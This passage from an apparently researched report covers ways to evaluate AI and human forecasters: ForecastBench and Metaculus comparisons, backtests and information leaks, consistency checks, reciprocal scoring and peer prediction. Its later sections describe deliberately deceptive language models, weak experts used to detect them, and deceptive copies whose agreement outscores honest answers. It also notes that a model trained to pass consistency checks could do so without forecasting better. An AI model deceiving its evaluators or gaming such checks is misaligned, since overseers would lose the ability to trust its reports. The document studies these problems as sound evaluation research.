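| 2050 | 40 | 60 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

For 24 years, the only questions that resolve are those answered yes, so the alarmist looks almost perfect and the calibrated forecaster looks far too cautious. The ranking reverses when the 60 negative answers all arrive together. Adding more questions would not help in the meantime, because any that resolved early would also be answered yes.

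In practice the distortion is harder to notice, because evaluators mix questions with different deadlines. Suppose the same forecaster also gives a 40% probability to each of 100 other events happening by the end of 2030, and 40 of them happen. An evaluator who scores every resolved question at that date will count 48 positive answers out of 108, or 44%, and may conclude that the forecaster is slightly underconfident. Leaving out the eight early answers until their own deadline passes fixes this. Paleka and colleagues' general rule is to use a question only if the evaluator could by now confirm every possible answer to it.

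Published tests of AI forecasters have broken this rule. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that revealed the answer. If an AI system can tell that a question about whether a civil war will start before 2036 has already been resolved, it can infer that the war has started. The bias can also favor "no". A question posed in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, for example, could not have resolved to "yes" before 2026, so any earlier answer had to be "no".

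Sorting questions by how long they took to resolve can mislead an evaluator even after every deadline has passed. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), which had to exclude 35 events because they resolved early, warns that this sorting makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. In the example, all 16 questions that resolve in the first ten years resolve yes, compared with 24 of the other 84 (29%). A forecaster who gave every question a 40% chance therefore seems to have set probabilities too low for the early group and too high for the later one.

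That may partly explain why the research group Rethink Priorities found that people on two forecasting websites overestimated the chance of a positive answer, and did so more as the time to resolution grew. If the researchers grouped forecasts by actual time to resolution, calibrated forecasters could have produced the same pattern.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* shows how far the correction can change a conclusion. Metaculus, one of those websites, had 41 questions asking when some AI development would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the community expected, which suggests that forecasters had underestimated AI. The author then checked all 41 and found 11 that the community had given at least a 25% chance of resolving by that date. Based on the middle of each probability range, about seven of the 11 should have resolved, but four had. In this small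 sample, forecasters had, if anything, expected AI to progress faster than it did.

One of the tournament's most striking results has the same weakness. Participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win Olympiad gold, so the question resolved in 2025 only because an AI system won gold that year. Otherwise it would still have been open and not counted among the 38. The forecasters did poorly even without this question. Superforecasters gave the three remaining AI results an average probability of only 12%, and experts gave them 30%.

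### Decisions to make before the wait

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems at the start but few of them later. The simplest way to protect against early resolution is to ask for a probability for each of several dates, as Tetlock did with 5, 10 and 25 years. Each probability has its own deadline, so after five years the evaluator can fairly score every five-year forecast, including those about events that haven't happened.

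Evaluators who collect forecasts for several dates can also check the forecaster's reasoning before any outcome is known. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance within five years implies 36% within ten (1 − 0.8²) and 67% within 25 (1 − 0.8⁵). Most people in the 1988 and 1997 groups raised their probabilities too little as the period lengthened. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula, but correct probabilities will also depart from it if the risk changes over time.

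The definition of the outcome must still be usable when the forecast is scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that examined old long-range forecasts, found many too imprecise to judge. It also warned that a statistic may no longer be reliably measured by the time someone needs it, so the evaluator should name a substitute in advance. One tournament avoids a vague definition of artificial general intelligence by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. The answer will be clear, but it will measure Bostrom's opinion, and it requires him to have one and be willing to state it.

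People will sometimes disagree about the outcome of even a carefully worded question, and the evaluator can then publish the score under each reading. When Tetlock and colleagues counted the border between China and India as changed, the 25-year score worsened from 0.15 to 0.17 for both experts and non-experts, so the comparison between the two groups did not change.

The record should also include people who drop out. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out of the tournament. If evaluators score only those who stayed, their results for experts cover only the patient and committed half. Evaluators should also record their choice of simple baselines, because picking one after seeing the results can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

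### When the forecaster has gone

After 25 years, most of the analysts will have retired, and an agency will have replaced its AI model many times. A score that arrives then is too late to help the agency decide whom to promote or which system to buy, or to help the forecasters learn from their mistakes.

The audit can still show which subjects are worth forecasting and which methods work. An agency that learned in 2022 that its experts add a lot on nuclear proliferation and nothing on borders could use that finding even with a new staff. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most on 25-year forecasts in Tetlock's data, and the tournament's median forecast also beat its typical participant. Lessons about particular errors don't last as well. Officials who learned from the tournament to expect faster AI progress would have to decide whether forecasters who have read the same results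 still have that bias.

An agency can keep a working copy of an AI system, which it can't do with an analyst who retires. A model's training can't cover events after its release, so in 2036 an evaluator could ask an archived 2026 model new questions about the intervening decade and score the answers immediately. The evaluator would have to cut off the model's access to search, keep later information out of its instructions, and choose questions that someone in 2026 might have asked. An agency that rents its model from a company would have to secure the right to keep a copy before the company retires the model.

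## AI forecasters on questions nobody can yet score

A ten-year forecast takes ten years to score fairly, so researchers have mostly tested AI forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. On those questions, the best systems now do about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. In December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professional forecasters on the website Metaculus had beaten a team of AI bots, but the margin was far too small to rule out chance.

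Officials often want answers to harder questions, such as what would happen if they chose one policy over another, or whether a disaster will strike in the next 25 years. Researchers have found several ways to test AI forecasters on such questions without waiting, though none fully replaces comparing forecasts with outcomes.

### How the two tests keep score

Each round of ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from statistics such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that for these market questions, the institute takes a forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means the forecaster beat the market. Superforecasters averaged −0.017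 (0.083, against 0.100 for the market), and the top AI system, from Cassi AI, averaged −0.022.

The 95% confidence intervals run from −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi. They overlap so much that either could lead the other by about as much as the superforecasters lead the market. On all questions together, the institute's test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. P-values this high mean that the data don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't establish that the forecasters are equally accurate.

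Metaculus compares teams. In spring 2026, ten professionals ("Pros") and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get into the team. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened).

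If the bots gave 40% to what happened and the Pros gave 50%, the bots score −22. The bots' average score was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The bots' typical probability for what happened could therefore be about 6% lower or higher than the Pros'.

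Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, so individual people still have an edge. Choosing the right bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

### A rival from 2024 and a price to copy

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* to the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

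The age of the forecasts matters less because the institute compares each forecaster with the market on the same questions. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had been lucky in their mix of questions, and found that adjusting for it changed their score by less than 0.001. But the comparison with the market assumes that markets are as hard to beat now as in 2024. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results are less open to this objection because the Pros forecast in the same season as the bots. The Pros could also read and discuss one another's forecasts.

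Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may simply copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". Copying the price shown would give a score of about +0.008, much worse than Cassi's −0.022, so copying alone can't explain the best results.

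The objection holds for most other systems. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. After allowing for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

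Intelligence agencies' questions seldom have a market price, so the 51.5 figure is more relevant to them than the 68.1 figure. Cassi's system does its own research, and its performance probably drops less without a market price, but nobody has published the same comparison for it.

### "If X, then Y" and "X causes Y"

The institute already uses AI forecasters on questions that nobody can score. In September 2026, it launched a dashboard on which a group of AI models estimates the probability of catastrophes (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). It justified this partly by the models' near-superforecaster accuracy on ForecastBench. But among the people in its 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks, so an AI system's short-run accuracy is little help in deciding which of its long-run forecasts to trust. Forecasts of AI catastrophes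 also depend on how fast AI improves, which both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but AI solved one within months.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also make conditional forecasts, such as how the risks would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Policy-makers need these because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives them little idea whether a particular action would change that chance.

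Alexander reports, without giving figures, that the institute tested AIs on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. Experts told him in November 2026 that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and that a new benchmark was a few months away.

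Conditional forecasts are hard to benchmark because most of their conditions never come true, so most of the forecasts can't be scored. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, an evaluator needs about 1,000 forecasts to get 100 scores. A government choosing between two policies will adopt at most one, so it can never check both of the forecasts it compared.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the policy-maker's question. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will probably be bad if the opposition wins an election, but voters may choose the opposition because the economy is already bad. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad on election day and the winner has no effect on it.

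| Economy on election day | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 20% | 20% |

If the opposition wins, the chance of a bad economy next year is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If the government wins, it is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. Both forecasts are correct, and an evaluator would find them calibrated over many such elections. But a voter who took them as advice would be wrong to think that electing the opposition doubles the risk.

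A forecaster can remove the error by making separate forecasts for good and bad economies, since the winner makes no difference within either. Real elections involve many such factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes separate tools for conditional forecasts and for the effects of a customer's own decisions. Alexander knows of no study of how well such methods work. The methods depend on someone including every factor that matters, and good calibration on the conditional forecasts would not reveal a missing one.

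### Worlds that can be replayed

In a computer game, an evaluator can observe what would have happened otherwise. According to Alexander, the institute is using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build rival empires. Researchers can run a saved game many times from the same point. If the Romans go to war in 620 of 1,000 runs, the right forecast was 62%, so researchers can check even a single forecast. They can also change one thing in the saved game, such as a ruler's form of government, and rerun it to measure the effect.

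Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the real world. The researchers hope the gaps between a system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in both, but they have no evidence of this yet.

A forecasting test based on the strategy game Freeciv has already exposed a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave 28 language models written reports on games between AI players and asked them to forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population. For each quantity, the models gave five percentiles, ranging from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with a proper scoring rule that, in effect, averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. They also checked whether models with better results on standard AI benchmarks forecast better.

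| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, shortest range | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, longest range | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that health measures end | −0.62 |
| Steady growth that ends in a similar crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
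| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

More capable models did worse when growth accelerated and then crashed. They were better at detecting the acceleration and extended it further, mostly by raising their highest estimates. They did better on series that grew steadily before crashing, so crashes alone did not cause the problem.

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends did not last, which puts any forecaster who extends a trend at a disadvantage. The measles data are more convincing because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962.

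Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. It made the correlation positive (+0.39) for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices, but its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

The problem did not appear on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, where more capable models had better Brier scores (+0.45). A forecaster who is certain that cases will exceed 1,000 gets a Brier score of 1 if there are only 900, whether the forecaster expected 1,100 or a billion. The size of that error would matter to a hospital deciding how many beds to buy. The institute planned to add questions about quantities to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

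### Checking a forecaster against itself

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed a test that needs neither outcomes nor a simulated world. An evaluator asks a model related questions and checks whether the answers are consistent with the laws of probability. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which.

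Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. These are five of them, for events P and Q.

| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same answer |
| Consequence | If P guarantees Q, then Q is at least as likely as P |
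| Conditional | The chance of P, times the chance of Q if P happens, equals the chance of both |
| Expected evidence | The chance of P equals its chances with and without Q, averaged by how likely Q is |

Small inconsistencies are normal, because a model often gives slightly different answers to the same question. To measure their size, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance in an election that one of them must win. For 60 cents each, a trader could sell the model two bets, one on each candidate, that pay $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out $1, making 20 cents whoever won.

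If the model kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the trick forever. The researchers therefore imagine a market that changes its price after each trade and pays according to the logarithmic score. With stakes of $100 (they use $1), a trader who moves an event's price from p to r receives

- 100 × ln(r / p) if the event happens, and
- 100 × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it does not.

A negative amount is a loss. The trader's best move is to bring both candidates from 60% to 50%. This loses $18.23 on the winner (100 × ln(0.5 / 0.6)) and earns $22.31 on the loser (100 × ln(0.5 / 0.4)), for a certain profit of $4.08. In general, if a model gives a to P and b to "not P", the guaranteed profit is

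−200 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least $1, roughly the profit from answers of 50% for P and 60% for "not P". Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is $5.71. This second error is more serious because an 89% chance of P implies an 11% chance of "not P", which is eleven times the 1% given.

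The conditional rule works in the same way, with three bets. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire, a 60% chance that it will last a year if they sign it, and a 45% chance that both will happen. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The trader moves the three prices to 55%, 67% and 37%, which are consistent, and earns the same amount whatever happens.

| What happens | Bet on signing | Bet on lasting if signed | Bet on both | Total |
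|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, and lasts | +$9.78 | +$11.71 | −$19.06 | $2.43 |
| Signed, but fails | +$9.78 | −$20.62 | +$13.27 | $2.43 |
| Never signed | −$10.84 | Refunded | +$13.27 | $2.43 |

An evaluator can therefore find a fault in a conditional forecast even if its condition never comes true.

### What consistency reveals about accuracy

Paleka and colleagues compared the size of models' consistency violations with their Brier scores on two sets of questions with known outcomes, one from forecasting websites and one written from news articles. A positive correlation means that more consistent models were also more accurate.

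| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation rule | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| *For comparison: errors on a general-knowledge exam* | *0.55* | *0.38* |

The conditional rule's strong result is probably partly due to luck, because it was the best of ten rules tested on a small number of models. All ten together predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam that involves no forecasting. Much of the correlation may reflect that better models do better at everything. If so, an agency choosing between two equally capable systems would learn less from the checks than a reader might expect from these figures.

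Forecasts can also be perfectly consistent and still terrible, because the rules only require them to fit together. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence rules. It fails the conditional rule, because half of 50% is 25%, but other bad forecasters pass every rule. One might give the ceasefire a 90% chance of being signed, a 90% chance of lasting if signed and an 81% chance of both. Another might give 10%, 10% and 1%. Both sets of forecasts are consistent, but at least one must be badly wrong.

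Removing the inconsistencies is guaranteed to improve the combined score of the three ceasefire forecasts, but it can make an individual forecast worse. The trader's profit equals the amount by which the trader's prices beat the model's forecasts on the logarithmic score across all three, and it is positive whatever happens. If the countries never sign, though, moving the first forecast from 50% to 55% makes that forecast worse, and the gain comes entirely from the forecast for both events.

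Paleka and colleagues tried such corrections on a small model, GPT-4o mini. They asked it related questions, worked out the trader's prices and used the corrected answer to the original question. The model became more consistent on the rules they used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. A developer who trained a model to pass the checks could therefore make it more consistent without improving its forecasts, and the checks would then no longer indicate accuracy.

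Consistency checks are more useful for finding faults than for certifying a system. An agency could run them on the day it receives a forecast and send back any set of answers that fails. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by 2028, to find out whether consistency predicts accuracy over longer periods.

Scores based on agreement between several forecasters, such as peer prediction, also avoid waiting for outcomes.

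### Backtests and leaks from the future

In a backtest, a model answers past questions as if their outcomes were still unknown, so the evaluator can score the answers at once. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built one from 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. AI agents researched each question using only material published before that date. They could not see prediction-market sites, which helps answer the complaint that agents copy market prices. On the 54 questions that also had a market, the leading agents did about as well as the market price, and the best three did slightly better. But 54 questions are too few to show a small difference, and on about a quarter of all questions the agents did worse on average than a constant answer of 50%.

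The result is only as good as the barrier between the agents and later events, and information can get past it in several ways.

- **Training data.** A model that learned from news published after the forecast date may remember the outcome. Without any research, the best model in this test scored only 55.0 on the index where always answering 50% scores 50, so the models probably did not know the answers.
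- **Updated pages.** A web page with an old address and date may contain newer text, or a list of recent headlines beside the article.
- **Search engines.** Later events can push a page up the rankings, and a search engine may write its summary of an old page today.
- **The choice of questions.** If someone writes questions from articles that report what happened, the wording or the selection can give away the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own questions were written with the outcomes visible.

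A filter can also leak the answer by removing too much. An earlier system, whose filter had access to the outcomes, blocked a genuine prediction about award nominations because it turned out to be right. If a filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, the remaining evidence is misleading. Wang and colleagues therefore used an AI reviewer that was given neither the question nor the answer and assessed only each page's publication date.

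In the runs that used only web search, the reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers had it examine a sample of 3,087 pages more carefully, it found later information in 14 that it had previously passed. If the sample was typical, about 1,400 pages with later information got through, though many of them were probably irrelevant to the question. Any such error could make the agents look better, so a poor backtest result is more convincing than a good one.

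Backtests can't yet cover long-range questions. A fair test of ten-year forecasts needs a model whose training data end at least ten years ago, and the training data of current language models are much too recent. Some economists instead backtest models on periods the training data already cover. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev developed checks for whether such a model's economic forecasts draw on knowledge of what came later. Such checks can detect the use of that knowledge, but an evaluator can't remove it by telling the model to ignore it.

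## Scores built from agreement instead of outcomes

Besides checking whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another, an evaluator can compare them with other respondents' answers and give the best scores to forecasters who predict those answers well. These scores are available as soon as the answers are in, even for questions that nobody will ever settle. They work if the truth is the main thing well-informed respondents have in common, and they fail if the respondents also share mistakes.

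### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to reward forecasts on unanswerable questions. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks both groups the same questions. Each forecaster's prize falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If a forecaster estimates that a policy would save 30,000 lives and the other group's median is 20,000, the forecaster is scored as being off by 10,000, regardless of how many lives the policy would save.

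A forecaster who expects the others to research a question carefully should do the same, because careful research is the best guide to what careful researchers will conclude. This makes an accurate answer the natural one to agree on, but forecasters could also settle on another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is stable, since anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. If the other two know that one of them always does the serious modelling, only 500 million remains stable, provided that such modelling leads everyone to the same number.

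In a more general model, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. The best forecast is then a weighted average of two guesses, one about the truth and one about the other forecasters' average. If everyone's evidence is unbiased, the two guesses are equal, and the forecaster reports that number. They are also equal if everyone's evidence is too low by the same amount and nobody knows it, and the prize does nothing to correct the error.

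The prize can also discourage forecasters from using a fact that the other team may not know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But only about five of the 50 would typically find it, too few to move the median much unless they convince their teammates.

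### A test on questions with answers

In June 2021 the researchers tried the method on ten questions that would have answers by the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people from an online panel to three groups. Everyone gave a median and four other percentiles for each quantity. In one group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In another, the prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third group was a control, with the same prizes awarded by lottery.

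The table shows each group's typical error, in standard deviations above or below the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for matching real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

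On median forecasts, people who tried to predict the superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as people who tried to predict the outcomes (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the control group. On all five percentiles combined, the group predicting outcomes did better (p = 0.03), but this measure is not a proper score. It adds up the squared distances between the five percentiles and the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number five times. The group predicting outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, which may explain its lead.

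The experiment is weaker evidence about questions whose outcomes are never observed, because the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on real outcomes, so participants who tried to match them were aiming at forecasts tied to reality. Participants' forecasts were also sometimes far from the superforecasters'. The reciprocal group's median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, close to the control group's 117,000 and far from the superforecasters' 75,000. The reciprocal group's prize probably helped by making people try harder, rather than by getting them to think like superforecasters. The typical participant in that group spent 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 minutes in the control group.

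### Thirteen pandemic policies

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They also estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted any one of 11 policies or either of two bundles of policies. Most of these answers could never be known. The forecasters had to assume that a policy began at once and everything else stayed the same, so they could ignore what a government's decision to adopt it would reveal about the state of the epidemic.

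The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with a median estimate of 48,000 lives saved in 2020. The estimates were 27,500 for the stay-at-home order alone, 20,750 for the mask mandate and zero for a $20 billion vaccine prize.

Later research supports parts of this ranking. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a European study found that bans on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than many that American authorities adopted.

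Total deaths were eventually counted, and the forecasts were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 285,000, but almost 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September, more than the 300,000 that forecasters typically gave as their 95th percentile for the whole year. A forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 deaths for 2020 would have been about 94,000 above the median forecast and would probably have lost prize money as a result.

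The agreement between the teams suggests that a third team would produce a similar ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct, because both teams drew on published epidemiological models, clinical research and news reports, probably many of the same ones.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason was that they thought their own team's median, even if inaccurate, was a good guide to the other team's. Forecasters who reason this way shift their forecasts towards their own team's median, so the range of forecasts understates how much they disagree.

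### Predicting other people's fears

The organisers of the 2022 existential risk tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that will not resolve for decades. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risks. This could be a sign that the lower estimates are more accurate, because someone who predicts others well may have understood their arguments better and may be a better forecaster in general.

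But people also tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose most participants put the risk of extinction at about 1%. Someone who agrees and assumes that everyone else does too will predict the others' answers almost perfectly. Someone who believes the risk is 20% and guesses that the others will say 10% will do badly, even though they allowed for a lot of disagreement. Each person's score would be the same whether the true risk was 1% or 20%.

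### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about others

Reciprocal scoring needs a panel whose forecasts are worth matching. Other methods are designed to get honest answers from ordinary respondents. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which people answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

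Suppose 60% of people think Sydney is Australia's capital and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 40% know it isn't, but expect 70% of people to get it wrong. On average, people predict that 18% will say no, but 40% do, so the correct answer scores higher even though most people got it wrong.

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original peer prediction method, which pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Two models, called the source and the target, answer the same question separately. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

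log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

For example, two models examine a satellite image of a building, and the target reports that it is a fertiliser plant. Without the source's answer, the expert gives that report a 40% chance.

| Source's answer | Expert's new probability | Source's score |
|---|---|---|
| Informative: explains correctly why it is a fertiliser plant | 80% | ln(0.8 / 0.4) = +0.69 |
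| Empty: "It could be several things" | 40% | ln(0.4 / 0.4) = 0 |
| Misleading: argues persuasively for an explosives factory | 10% | ln(0.1 / 0.4) = −1.39 |

The evaluator adds up these scores over many questions, using each model in turn as source and target, without anyone having to find out what the building is.

### What the honesty theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior, meaning they have the same beliefs about how different models' answers are related. No model can then expect a better score by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. This is because, when the expert is honest, the average score measures how much information one answer carries about another, and a model can't add information by distorting its answer or leaving things out.

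In the theorem, "honest" means only that a model reports the answer it arrived at, even if that answer is wrong. Dishonest reporting can also score as well as honest reporting. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert expected this, each answer would carry as much information about the others as before, so the scores would be just as high.

Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior unrealistic, since developers may train models on different data. They prove a second theorem without it, in which honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are many participants and experts. The models' priors must still differ only by a limited amount and be independent draws from the same population. Independence is also a demanding condition, because developers train their models on much of the same text, so 50 models may provide far less variety than 50 independent draws.

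### Small judges for large models

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The 37,079 questions came from existing tests in 85 fields, and the researchers used the known answers only to check their results.

In one experiment, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. This second round recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on grades that a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the answers directly.

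Small judges that grade answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction could still separate honest from deceptive models more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer alone gains little from the informant, but one who can't must rely on the informant, so honest information helps a lot and false information does a lot of damage.

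Some of their other results are less favourable. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
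| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked best with a small expert, but direct grading by the largest judge worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, answers with higher peer prediction scores were more likely to be wrong. An agency should therefore probably use direct grading if it has a trustworthy judge about as capable as the system under test, and use peer prediction only when there is no such judge.

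Small experts weren't always better at spotting deception either. In a separate test, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored the honest version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model higher on 81% of questions, about the same rate as the best small experts achieved against larger models. A different expert of the same size did so on only 67%. The choice of expert matters a lot, and Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several on a small set of questions with known answers.

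The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was strong in biology (0.82) and mathematics (0.80), near zero in the humanities (0.02), and negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Questions about foreign governments are probably more like those in the humanities and general knowledge than those in mathematics.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and the expert knows how often the two systems agree. The table gives the average peer prediction score for three such pairs.

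| Mistakes | Accuracy of each system | How often they agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 82% | 0.22 |
| Independent | 80% | 68% | 0.07 |
| Identical | 60% | 100% | 0.69 |

The least accurate pair gets by far the best score, 0.69, and would get the same score if both systems were right only 10% of the time. A system can also lose points for giving the right answer. If its answer lowers the probability the expert assigns to a common mistake from 60% to 30%, and the target makes that mistake, the system scores −0.69.

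Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem when they told some models to deceive. With four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored better when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored better when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The deceptive copies were all following the same instruction, so their answers could agree without being true.

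### How often language models err alike

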